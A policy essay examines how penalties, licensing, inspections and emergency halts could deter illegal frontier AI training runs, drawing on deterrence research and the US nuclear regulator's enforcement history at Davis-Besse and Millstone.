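Stopping a training run by mistake does less harm than recalling a product. Fable had hundreds of millions of users when Anthropic switched it off, whereas nobody outside the company relies on a half-trained model. If chips rent for $2 an hour, leaving 100,000 of them idle costs $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million for two weeks, and less if they can do other work. A two-week stop is therefore worthwhile if it has more than about a 7% chance of preventing a $1 billion disaster, the smallest that would count by property damage under the FRONTIER Act. That threshold is far below any civil standard of proof, which supports letting officials act early on modest evidence.

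The calculation doesn't account for abuse. A two-week delay can decide which company releases a model first, so an official could help a favored firm by stopping a rival's training run, even if a court later overturned the order. Chip licenses would make this easier, because a company can defy a letter ordering it to stop and argue its case in court, but it can't run a locked chip. One safeguard is to split the signing key so that cutting off a developer requires both the agency and a judge.

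*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States lacks proportionate remedies for security problems in AI models. An agency could require extra tests, a cap on further operations or sealed checkpoints before ordering a complete stop to a training run.

Congress could let the Secretary halt a run within the hour and still require that the developer receive the evidence the next day and a hearing before an independent judge within a week. The run would stay paused throughout. Officials would also have much less room for favoritism if they had to show that a run was about to pass 10^26 operations without permission, rather than decide whether catastrophe was imminent.

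## Penalties and deterrence

Governments threaten punishment mainly to discourage developers from starting an illegal training run, since punishment can't undo one. Whether the threat works depends on how much a developer stands to gain and how likely it thinks punishment is.

### When a fine is too small

The economist Gary Becker published the standard model of deterrence in 1968, in an essay that a later volume reprints as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). Becker treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. People do it if they expect to gain more from it than from the best lawful use of their time and money. In the simplest version, a penalty deters an offense if

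p × F > b

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *b* is the extra gain from the offense.

This version assumes that offenders can estimate *p* and *F*, put a money value on any punishment, and pay the penalty. It assumes that they bear the penalty personally and keep the gain even if they are caught. It also assumes that they are *risk neutral*, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million bothers them as much as a certain loss of $1 million. Becker's full model allows for other attitudes to risk.

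Suppose a company expects an illegal 100-day training run to earn it $2 billion more than any lawful project would. (These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows what such a run would be worth.) A fine of $1 million a day, the minimum in Hawley's U.S. Senate bill, would total $100 million, or 5% of the gain, so the company would go ahead even if it were certain to be fined. It would take 2,000 days of fines, or about five and a half years, to cancel the gain.

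Fines based on revenue can be much larger. If the company has annual revenue of $50 billion, the 10% maximum in ControlAI's British draft is $5 billion. That fine outweighs a $2 billion gain from breaking the rule, and so deters the company, only if the company puts its chance of paying above 40%. The draft's additional fine for continuing offenses could add about $685 million over 100 days, which lowers the threshold to 35%.

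If the court also confiscates the $2 billion gain, getting caught costs the company $7 billion, and the threshold falls to 29%. If the company instead keeps the gain and delays a $5 billion fine through five years of appeals, earning 10% a year on the money, the fine costs it $3.1 billion in today's terms, and the threshold rises to 64%.

Research on corporate fraud suggests that even 40% may be optimistic. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors, and regulators, investors and reporters examined them more closely. According to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, this scrutiny exposed three times as much fraud as was found at other companies. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, infer that investigators normally detect only about a third of corporate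 frauds. The true share could be lower, because the added scrutiny may also have missed some frauds.

A large training run is harder to hide than a false entry in the accounts, but detecting one doesn't guarantee a fine. If investigators have a one-in-three chance of detecting an illegal run, prosecutors bring charges in 80% of detected cases, and 70% of those end in a conviction and a full fine, the company has about a 19% chance of paying. The expected cost of a $5 billion fine is then about $930 million, less than half the gain.

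For a risk-neutral offender, only the product of the probability of punishment (*p*) and the size of the penalty (*F*) matters. A legislature could therefore save money by employing fewer investigators and threatening larger penalties. Becker thinks this may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals but punished them severely. The saving is limited because offenders cannot pay fines larger than their wealth.

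### What prison adds

A start-up with $500 million in assets can't pay a $5 billion fine. If it expects to gain $2 billion from an illegal training run, no fine will deter it, even if it is certain to get caught. Becker generally prefers fines to prison, which costs the public money, but accepts that fines are not enough when the harm exceeds what the offender can pay.

Prison also punishes managers, who don't pay their company's fines. Suppose an executive owns 0.1% of the company's shares and will get a $20 million bonus if its next model is released first. A $5 billion fine costs her about $5 million as a shareholder, so she still gains even if the company is certain to pay it. She would have to serve a prison sentence herself, and the company couldn't reimburse her for the lost years.

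A long sentence deters few people if convictions are rare. A 20-year sentence with a 1% chance of conviction has an expected length of 73 days, compared with a year for a two-year sentence with a 50% chance. Becker points out that people with high earnings lose more by going to prison, and so have more reason to spend money on careful planning, good lawyers and appeals. This applies to AI executives, who can afford all of these.

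Companies have so far had little reason to fear criminal penalties. Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* that companies rarely face criminal sanctions and mostly deal with civil suits and regulators.

Prison prevents some crime by confining offenders, an effect called *incapacitation*. This works less well on companies, because if an AI company's chief executive goes to prison, the board can appoint another and its computing cluster can keep running.

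### Certainty and severity

In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin picks out five studies that he finds convincing on whether the threat of prison prevents crime.

- *Unpaid fines.* A randomized trial tested ways of getting people to pay fines that courts had ordered. An imminent threat of jail, even for a short time, worked very well.
- *Three strikes.* California threatened people with 25 years or more for a third serious felony. Researchers compared people who had two such convictions with similar people who had stood trial for a second but received a lesser conviction. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the first group, but the cost of imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.
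- *Gun crimes.* Richmond, Virginia, sent felons who committed gun crimes to federal court, where sentences were much longer. Comparisons with juveniles and with other cities showed no apparent effect on homicide.
- *Turning 18 in Florida.* Penalties rise sharply when offenders move from juvenile to adult court. Their offending did not fall detectably at that age.
- *Turning 18 nationally.* In a survey of young men, the perceived chance of jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached adulthood. There was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

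Nagin concludes that making a long sentence longer has little or no effect, whereas a short sentence can deter if it is nearly certain.

The evidence that policing deters crime is stronger. In one randomized experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols at high-crime locations, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. After German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, but fraud, which visible patrols do less to prevent, changed less. Nagin argues from studies like these that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Nagin also thinks police deter crime mainly by being present, as "sentinels", rather than by solving crimes afterwards.

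Mears and Stafford (2025) argue in *Getting Deterrence Right* that the certainty of punishment can't be neatly separated from its severity and speed, and that most studies ignore how the three interact. Becker's formula supports their point, because doubling *p* achieves nothing if *F* is zero. Mears and Stafford also think it is still unclear under what conditions legal punishment deters crime.

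Researchers are less sure how much the speed of punishment affects deterrence. In a literature review for the research firm NSI (2024), the psychologist Tom Tyler ranks it second, behind certainty and ahead of severity. Nagin considers its effect ambiguous even in theory, since some people would rather get a prison sentence over with. The theory is clearer for company fines, because a company always benefits from paying later.

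### What works on companies

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies of how legal measures affect corporate offending. It found 265 eligible studies, but many did not report enough data, and most of the averages it could calculate rested on fewer than ten results. The table gives its findings for offending by companies, as opposed to individuals or whole regions.

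| Approach | Examples | Average effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Law | New or amended statutes | Very small and borderline (5 results) |
| Punishment | Fines, prosecutions, corporate probation | No significant effect in any of three averages (17 results) |
| Regulatory policy | Inspections, agency resources | Significant reduction in one average (8 results), but not in three others (24 results) |
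| Combinations | Several of the above | Small but significant reduction (6 results) |

Across all the levels Simpson and colleagues studied, 16 of 25 average effects pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, and none of those four was for punishment alone. Some pointed towards more offending, possibly because companies that consider a regulator unfair become defiant, though Simpson and colleagues call this explanation speculative. In the few comparisons they could make, the weaker study designs showed more deterrence, which suggests that some of the apparent effect isn't real.

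*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) reanalyzed the evidence using 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Combinations of measures again worked most consistently, for both individuals and companies. The paper recommends regular inspections along with some cooperation or education. 3ie, which grades evidence reviews, has high confidence in the earlier review by Simpson and colleagues but low confidence in the 2016 paper, so the later result needs more caution. *Protocol for Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) sets out a plan for an updated review.

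Kluin and colleagues describe 33 studies that followed companies over time, mostly in the United States and Europe, and again find limited and mixed evidence of deterrence. New laws or criminal sanctions reduced reoffending in some studies, while sanctions made little difference in others. Larger companies tend to offend more, and a few companies commit a disproportionate share of offenses. Among 567 Dutch companies handling hazardous substances, for example, 11% committed a third of all detected violations between 2007 and 2021.

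This research gives a legislature little reason to expect that a higher maximum penalty will work on its own. But the studies are too few and too weak to show that punishing companies is useless, and they mostly compare more punishment with less, not with none.

### A few very rich companies

Many of the street-crime studies concern teenagers or people with criminal records, who may decide quickly and know little about sentencing law. An AI company plans a training run months ahead and can pay lawyers to estimate the penalty. The severity of a penalty may therefore matter more to AI companies than to street offenders, as long as the companies think somebody will impose it.

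The studies of companies are more relevant, but they mostly cover offenses such as pollution, unsafe workplaces and false accounts, where the gain is often small compared with the value of the company. An AI developer might believe that its survival depends on its next model, or that a rival will build something dangerous if it doesn't get there first. The gain from breaking a training limit, *b* in Becker's terms, could therefore be far larger than in any of the studies, and part of it would not be financial.

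A more basic problem is that deterrence research measures falls in the rate of offending, whereas a limit on frontier training may have to prevent nearly every violation. Suppose ten companies each have a 5% chance of an illegal training run in a given year, so that the chance of at least one such run is about 40%. If a new policy cuts each company's chance by 23%, the chance of at least one run is still about 32%. A 23% fall in robberies would be considered a success, but here it would leave most of the danger in place.

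Focused deterrence, a strategy used against street crime, involves identifying the few people responsible for much of a city's violence and warning them directly about what will happen if it continues. In the best-known example, police in Boston called youth gangs to meetings and told them that a serious act of violence would bring every available legal penalty down on the whole gang. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, a review of 50 controlled evaluations, found that crime fell by 23% relative to comparison groups. Nagin warns that later evaluations have found more modest effects than the early ones.

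An AI agency could use a similar method more easily because it would know all the leading developers by name. It could also station an inspector in each large data center, whereas no police force could put an officer on every street corner. These inspectors would be sentinels in Nagin's sense, and a few dozen of them might raise the chance of detection well above 40%. Licensing therefore makes certainty of detection fairly cheap for known developers. For outsiders, enforcers would still depend on tips and supplier reports, and *p* would remain low.

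### Starting with persuasion

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators handle violations using an *enforcement pyramid*. Regulators start at the base with persuasion and escalate only if the company doesn't respond. The next steps are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the license and finally revocation. Regulators settle most cases near the base, partly because companies know they could eventually lose their license. If a company starts cooperating, regulators move back down the pyramid.

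Under AI licensing, a developer that submits a weekly compute total three days late might get a phone call. If it is late again, it gets a written warning, then a fine. If it is still late after six months, it loses permission to train until it fixes its reporting. This approach saves staff time for serious cases and avoids antagonizing companies that make honest mistakes.

Schell-Busey and colleagues found that combinations of measures worked best, which they see as similar to what Braithwaite recommends. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite 2016) calls their assessment long overdue but acknowledges the limits of the available studies. The results support his recommendation only indirectly, because a study can show that inspections and fines work well together without showing that regulators should try persuasion first.

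The pyramid also depends on the regulator being able to notice a violation, respond, and try again if the response fails. Frontier training may not allow a second attempt, because a single undetected run could produce a dangerous model whose weights are then copied and can't be recovered. Even if the regulator detects the run, a policy of warning first offenders makes *F* zero for the first offense, so a company that expects to gain $2 billion from a violation has a financial incentive to commit it.

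Ayres and Braithwaite's approach can accommodate some of this, because Braithwaite treats starting with persuasion as a presumption that regulators can set aside for good reason. An agency could use persuasion and warnings for late reports, poor record-keeping and small counting errors. If a developer trained without permission, the agency could immediately order it to stop and refer the case to prosecutors. It would also treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a serious violation in itself, since the refusal may be the last warning the agency gets.

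The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, as the Office of Rep. Trahan describes them, are a reasonable version of the same compromise, because the Commerce Secretary could skip the usual notice when the danger is too close to wait. None of this helps with a developer outside the regulatory system, whose first contact with the government will be near the top of the enforcement pyramid, where the penalties are harshest.

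### Closing a company down

The largest penalty a government could impose on a company is dissolution, the "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders-Casar bill. For a developer worth $500 billion, even a 0.4% chance of dissolution has an expected cost of $2 billion, enough to cancel the gain in the earlier example. In theory, then, officials would hardly ever need to dissolve a company, provided developers believed that they might.

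The collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, is the usual example of what a criminal case can do to a company. In March 2002 federal prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. Clients were leaving before the trial. After a jury convicted the firm in June, it stopped auditing public companies, because the securities regulator doesn't allow convicted felons to do that work.

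Arthur Andersen collapsed because it lost its clients and its permission to practice. It could have survived its criminal sentence, a $500,000 fine and five years' probation. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were wrong, but by then almost nothing of the firm remained.

Since then, prosecutors have often used *deferred prosecution agreements* with large companies. They file charges but agree to drop them after a few years if the company admits the facts, pays a penalty and improves its controls, sometimes under an outside monitor. In a *non-prosecution agreement*, they don't file charges at all. These agreements spare employees and customers who did nothing wrong, but managers also learn from them that a large company will probably survive if it breaks the law.

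The case of the bank HSBC shows how a severe automatic penalty can protect an offender. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion over failures to prevent money laundering. A money-laundering conviction would have required its American regulator to hold a hearing on revoking its charter. Republican staff of a House committee later reported that Justice Department leaders, fearing for the financial system, had overruled prosecutors who wanted to bring charges.

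The government's dealings with Boeing suggest similar reluctance even after a company breaks its agreement. Boeing made a deferred prosecution agreement in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The department then made a non-prosecution agreement, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025. Some AI companies, like Boeing, are major defense suppliers.

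Some of prosecutors' reluctance to charge large companies may rest on a mistaken lesson from the collapse of Arthur Andersen. The lawyer Gabriel Markoff studied publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of its conviction. Andersen was unusually vulnerable because auditors need a license and depend on clients and investors trusting them. An AI developer owns data centers and models that would keep their value after a conviction. Prosecutors could therefore probably convict one without destroying it, unless the statute required dissolution.

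Prosecutors would be much less willing to dissolve a leading developer. Hundreds of millions of people might lose a service they use every day, and rivals, possibly foreign ones, could hire its researchers. Somebody would also have to take charge of its model weights. Unless there had been a disaster, prosecutors would probably settle.

Licensing offers a more believable threat than a criminal ban. An agency could bar a company that breaks the limits from training new models for two years while letting it keep selling the ones it has. Customers would lose little, but the company would fall behind its competitors, which is what it most wants to avoid. If its management could not be reformed, the government could force a sale to another licensee.

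A deferred prosecution agreement can achieve something similar by setting compute caps and placing a monitor inside the company. But prosecutors would negotiate these terms case by case after the offense, usually without engineers of their own. In Britain, such agreements cover only a list of mainly financial crimes, so Parliament would have to add AI offenses to the list.

### Deterring lawful research

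A penalty large enough to stop an illegal training run can also discourage lawful work that looks similar. Suppose a research project is worth $10 million to a company, but its lawyers see a 1% chance that a court will wrongly find it illegal. With a $5 billion fine, the expected cost is $50 million, so the company drops the project. It would go ahead if the fine were $100 million, because the expected cost would then be $1 million.

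The projects at risk include safety research. ControlAI's definition of automated AI research covers using AI agents to design evaluation methods for other AI systems and to check the design of specialized chips. If a university team let an agent choose how to test other models for dangerous behavior, without a person approving each main stage in advance, the researchers could face the same maximum sentence as someone building a superintelligence. Many researchers would reasonably choose another topic to avoid that risk.

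Under the same draft, people accused of intentionally developing or facilitating superintelligence could not defend themselves by showing that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". This closes a loophole, since any developer could claim to be working on medicine. But it would also deny that defense to a laboratory that really was improving a model's ability to design toxic molecules in order to screen drugs for side effects.

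The draft has more careful rules for the precautions that the Secretary of State would prescribe for AI developers. The Secretary of State would have to explain to Parliament why these precautions are no more restrictive than the identified threats require, and keep the burden on each developer in proportion to its risk. Parliament could apply the same test to the list of forbidden research activities.

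Becker would set a fine equal to the harm an offense does plus the cost of catching the offender, so that people still do things whose benefits exceed that total. This rule helps little when the possible harm is a catastrophe, because almost any fine looks too small. Legislators can still limit how much harmless research the penalties deter by setting a numerical limit far above what most researchers use and reserving the heaviest penalties for people who knowingly exceed it. For example, a university team that uses 10^22 operations would be far below a limit of 10^26.

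Governments can also reward compliance. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could choose to be certified by private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees, in exchange for protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If that protection were worth $3 billion to the company in the earlier example and an illegal run would forfeit it, getting caught would cost $8 billion instead of $5 billion. The threshold would fall from 40% to 25% without a larger fine. People harmed by misuse would bear part of the cost, since they might no longer be able to sue the developer.

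## Nuclear power: the enforcement record

American nuclear law has combined licensing with criminal penalties since the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Every civilian reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which also inspects the plants and imposes civil penalties. The act makes willful violations a crime and forbids anyone outside the government's program to build nuclear weapons.

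### What the crimes carry

The criminal penalties appear in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*.

| Offense | Prison | Maximum fine in the act |
|---|---|---|
| Willfully breaking most of the act's other rules | Up to 2 years; up to 20 with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | $5,000; $20,000 with that intent |
| Willfully having a reactor, plutonium or enriched uranium without the required license | Up to 10 years; up to life with that intent | $10,000; $20,000 with that intent |
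| Knowingly helping to develop, make or acquire an atomic weapon | 25 years to life | $2 million |
| Using such a weapon, or having one and threatening to use it | 30 years to life | $2 million |

A general federal sentencing law allows fines of up to $250,000 for an individual who commits a felony, so the smaller fines matter less than they appear to.

The 20-year maximum sentence in Sanders and Casar's bill, S. 5493, would be shorter than the 25-year minimum for developing a nuclear weapon, although they describe it as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". They may have had in mind a separate terrorism law, which sets a 20-year maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons program. Their comparison would have been closer before 2004, when the maximum for developing a weapon was 10 years, or life for someone who intended to harm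 the United States.

In addition, the AI bill (S. 5493) covers reckless as well as knowing conduct, whereas prosecutors in a weapons case must prove that the accused acted knowingly. A lower maximum penalty for the AI offense is therefore reasonable, even though the sponsors' description of nuclear law is wrong.

Different agencies investigate violations of the nuclear weapons ban and of the licensing rules. The U.S. Code gives the Attorney General the lead on the weapons ban. The NRC has its own investigators for the companies it licenses and asks the Justice Department to prosecute if they find a crime.

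### How the NRC grades violations

At operating reactors, the NRC grades most problems by how much they raise the risk of an accident, from green, the mildest, through white and yellow to red. Violations that were willful, did actual harm or obstructed its oversight instead get a severity level from IV, the mildest, to I. A white finding or a level III violation is serious enough for *escalated enforcement*, which means a formal notice of violation and possibly a fine or an order. The NRC can suspend or revoke a company's license, order it to change how it operates, and bar individuals from the industry.

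Many companies avoid fines for their violations. According to the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024, a company may avoid a fine for its first level III violation in two years if the violation was not willful and the company fixed the cause. It may also avoid a fine for a later violation if it found the problem itself. Colored findings don't normally lead to fines unless they had actual consequences.

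The table combines that report with 2025 figures from Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated actions | 73 | 71 |
| Notices without a fine | 54 | 56 |
| Notices with a proposed fine | 14 | 12 |
| Orders and other actions | 5 | 3 |
| Total proposed fines | $188,000 | $203,400 |
| Fines proposed against reactor owners | None | None |

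The NRC can impose fines of up to $372,240 per violation per day, a maximum it did not raise for inflation in 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026). All the fines it proposed in 2025 totaled less than the maximum for one violation lasting one day.

Dishonesty doesn't always lead to a fine either. In 2024 the NRC found that a technician at the Hatch plant in Georgia had falsified radiation surveys, and it sent the owner a notice but did not fine it. Another company was accused of willfully falsifying calibration certificates for equipment used to test nuclear plants. It went to mediation with the NRC, promised corrective action, and received neither a citation nor a fine.

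The NRC regards a high share of notices without fines as a good sign, because it suggests that companies find and correct their own mistakes. That may be right, but fines averaging $17,000 are too small to make a reactor owner comply. If owners do comply, they must have other reasons, such as constant inspection or the cost of a shutdown.

Prosecutions are rare. The NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report* for fiscal 2025 counts 62 closed investigations, including 25 into discrimination against workers who had raised concerns and 10 into false statements. It highlights one prosecution under the Atomic Energy Act, but doesn't give the number of cases that investigators referred to the Justice Department. According to the enforcement report, investigators confirmed willful wrongdoing in nine cases in calendar 2024 and did not confirm it in 41.

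The process is also slow compared with a training run. In 2024 the NRC took an average of 101 days after the inspection ended to complete an ordinary escalated case. Cases that needed its investigators took an average of 229 days, usually counted from when the investigators delivered their report.

### Davis-Besse

The incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio is the best test of the two systems together, because both the NRC and prosecutors acted on it. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called it the most serious safety issue in the American nuclear power industry since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

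The plant's reactor sits in a steel vessel whose lid is called the reactor head. Control rods pass through 69 nozzles in the head, and the cooling water contains boric acid. If a nozzle cracks, the acid can leak out and eat into the steel. If a nozzle breaks off, coolant escapes through the hole.

In August 2001, after other plants had found cracks, the NRC told operators of similar reactors to report how they were checking for cracks. Any operator that did not plan to inspect by December 31 had to explain why its reactor was safe to run. FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refueling shutdown in late March 2002. According to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006), the subsidiary's staff had estimated that a shutdown starting in January would last 45 days instead of 34 and require more spending on replacement electricity.

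The company sent the NRC five letters that autumn. In one, it said workers had inspected the entire head in 1996. An engineer who approved the letter had filmed that inspection, and the video showed that the access ports were too small and badly placed for workers to see the whole head. In another letter, it said it had cleaned the head in 2000, although the engineer responsible knew substantial acid deposits remained. The company also sent a calculation in which the risk of core damage was acceptably low, but the calculation relied on the false account of the 1996 inspection.

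NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant by the end of the year, but they dropped it and agreed to let the reactor run until mid-February. About three weeks after the shutdown, workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel head, where only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the coolant. In the NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005), a senior official said the agency would have closed the plant immediately if it had known about the leak.

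The plant stayed shut for two years while the company replaced the head, improved other safety systems and changed its management, and the penalties came later.

| Who | NRC | Prosecutors and courts |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary | $5.45 million fine (April 2005) | $28 million and a deferred prosecution agreement (January 2006) |
| David Geisen, engineering manager | Five-year ban, overturned in 2009 | Three convictions; four months of home confinement, three years of probation, 200 hours of community service |
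| Andrew Siemaszko, system engineer | Five-year ban, until April 2010 under a settlement | Three convictions; probation |
| Prasoon Goyal, design engineer | One-year ban | Deferred prosecution agreement |
| Rodney Cook, contractor | No ban | Acquittal |
| Dale Miller and Steven Moffitt, managers | Five-year bans | No charges |

EHS Today's *Former FirstEnergy Employees Banished from Nuclear Industry* lists the bans on the company's managers and on Goyal. The Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008) gives Geisen's sentence.

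All the criminal charges concerned false statements rather than running a reactor with a corroded head. Geisen and Siemaszko were convicted over letters that existed only because the company held a license and had to answer the regulator's questions. Under a ban on unsafe reactors without licensing, prosecutors would have had to prove what the engineers knew about the corrosion itself.

Financial penalties were a weak deterrent. In the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), an official said the penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained by misleading the NRC and delaying the inspection. But if that gain was about $28 million, the penalty and the NRC's fine together would have deterred the company only if it thought its chance of getting caught was above 84%.

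Representative Dennis Kucinich called the $28 million penalty "a slap on the wrist", as The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine* reports. It came to about 3% of FirstEnergy's annual income of $878 million. FirstEnergy could not legally add either penalty to customers' bills, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). Repairs and replacement power during the long shutdown cost about $600 million, some 18 times the two penalties combined.

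FirstEnergy later got into trouble over the same plant again, this time for corruption rather than safety. Nuclear News' *FirstEnergy charged with fraud, agrees to $230 million fine* (2021) describes a $61 million scheme to win state subsidies for Davis-Besse and another reactor.

### One engineer, two verdicts

A jury found Geisen guilty beyond reasonable doubt, and the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals affirmed his convictions in *USA v. David Geisen* (2010). The NRC's licensing board had set aside his ban in 2009, even though it needed only to find misconduct more likely than not to uphold it.

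The results could differ because the trial judge had allowed the jury to convict Geisen if he had deliberately avoided learning the truth, whereas the NRC's staff had accused him of actually knowing it. Katyal, Moreno and Smeltzer (2010) defended the judge's instruction in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, citing evidence that Geisen knew the letters were very likely false. A lower standard of proof is therefore little help to an agency whose rules require it to prove more about the person's state of mind.

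David Geisen's ban from the nuclear industry took effect immediately in January 2006, and he asked for a hearing the next month. In the NRC's *In the Matter of David Geisen* (2006), the commissioners refused to delay his hearing for the criminal case, but they later decided that it should wait. By the time he won, he had been out of the industry for more than three and a half years. An AI law that allows immediate bans on individuals should set a hearing deadline that applies even during a prosecution.

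### Millstone

Shutdowns cost even more at Millstone, a plant with three reactors on the Connecticut coast. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer, complained that workers at the oldest reactor were moving spent fuel into its storage pool sooner after shutdown than the rules allowed. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996. NRC inspectors found that the plant no longer matched the safety documents on which its licenses were based, and by that spring all three reactors were shut down. The owner, Northeast Utilities, could not restart any of them until the commissioners voted to allow it.

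One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the oldest never ran again. The NRC fined the owner $2.1 million in 1997, then a record. In 1999 the owner's subsidiaries pleaded guilty to 25 felonies, some of them for water pollution, and the company agreed to pay $10 million. Repairs and replacement electricity cost more than $1 billion, over 80 times the two penalties combined.

The NRC caused that loss without revoking a license, by withholding its consent until the owner had fixed the plant. A closed reactor earns nothing, and its owner still has to supply its customers with electricity. An AI agency could similarly impose a loss by refusing to approve a developer's next training run, although a developer with models already on sale would probably lose less at first.

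### Was the regulator too close to the industry?

*Regulatory capture* is the tendency of an agency to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Critics of the NRC have cited both plants as examples. In 1997 the GAO examined Millstone and two other troubled sites and found that the NRC had known about safety problems for years without forcing the owners to fix them.

In December 2002, the NRC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, concluded that staff had let the Davis-Besse reactor keep running largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The inspector general's report also criticized the NRC for in effect requiring absolute proof of danger to close a plant, rather than reasonable assurance of safety to keep it open. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed these findings and said the decision was based on safety.

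In its 2004 report, the GAO put more weight on poor judgment. NRC inspectors had seen signs of the leak at Davis-Besse but hadn't recognized their importance, and staff had relied on a flawed risk estimate. The NRC's own task force also found that the agency had failed to put together information it already had, and made 51 recommendations, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The evidence of capture is therefore mixed, but the case is worrying for supporters of AI licensing whether or not the NRC was captured. In November 2001 the NRC already had the legal power to shut down the reactor and a draft order to do it, so a stronger statute would not have helped.

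Defenders of the NRC point to the industry's safety record. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* says that 90 of 95 reactors were in the top performance category for 2025, and the NRC issued no red findings in the 12 years through the end of 2024.

Some of these figures depend on how thoroughly inspectors check. In its northeastern region, the NRC recorded an average of 2.7 minor violations per reactor in 2020, when the pandemic kept many inspectors away, and 5.7 in 2024. The NRC thinks the increase across its regions probably came from inspectors returning to the plants and checking full samples again, so the low 2020 figure doesn't show that reactors were safer. Emergency shutdowns and equipment failures are better evidence of safety because they happen whether or not an inspector is present.

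### Lighter oversight since 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 in May 2025, directing the NRC to reform its rules and reduce unnecessary burdens. The next month he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson. Congress had already asked for more efficient oversight in the 2024 ADVANCE Act, so the changes that followed did not all come from the president.

In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted for changes that, together with others from 2025 and 2026, cut routine inspection hours by 38%. The agency's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) justifies the cut by citing the plants' improved performance since 2000 and some inspections that took a lot of time but found very little. Each operating plant will keep its two resident inspectors.

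Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that resources for security inspections will fall by half and that teams will check a plant's cybersecurity every three years instead of every two. Self-reported white findings will no longer count toward closer oversight, which gives owners a reason to look for problems. Staff will also be able to change the oversight process without a vote of the commissioners, unless a majority of them asks for one.

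Plant owners will also take over the mock attacks that test their guards, so they will be designing tests they have an interest in passing. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC will stop leading these drills by 2028 and only observe them.

*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes further proposed changes, a broad revision of the rules for licensing and overseeing existing and new reactors. In a letter of September 18, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur counted 27 rulemakings under the executive order. Murray and Kaptur support efficient regulation but asked what decline in performance would lead the NRC to restore a requirement it had removed.

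The NRC may be right that it can safely inspect less. But fewer inspections will produce fewer findings even if nothing at the plants improves, and somebody could later cite the lower count as a reason for further cuts. The criminal penalties in the Atomic Energy Act have not changed. Enforcement of an AI licensing statute could weaken in the same way, with fewer people checking compliance and no change to the law's text. A president who disliked a criminal ban could get a similar result by telling prosecutors to work on other cases.

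### What carries over to AI

Nuclear plants and frontier data centers are both few, large and easy to find. At the NRC's rate of two resident inspectors per plant, an AI agency could cover 40 large data centers with 80 inspectors.

The NRC's grading system would be harder to copy. Its engineers can measure steel thickness and workers' radiation doses and compare them with fixed limits. They can also estimate the chance of an accident from decades of data on pumps and valves, though Davis-Besse shows that false inputs can ruin the estimate. An AI inspector can count the operations in a training run but has no settled standard for how capable a model can safely be at hacking or manipulation. An AI agency could therefore grade late reports and compute overruns fairly reliably, but if it gave a model a red finding for dangerous abilities, the developer could dispute both the test and the scale.

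Nuclear enforcement is an even poorer guide to dealing with outsiders. Anyone building a reactor or a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, and the government controls who may possess enriched uranium and plutonium. AI chips are expensive, but companies sell millions of them for lawful work, so an enforcer has to work out which of many ordinary buyers plans an illegal training run.

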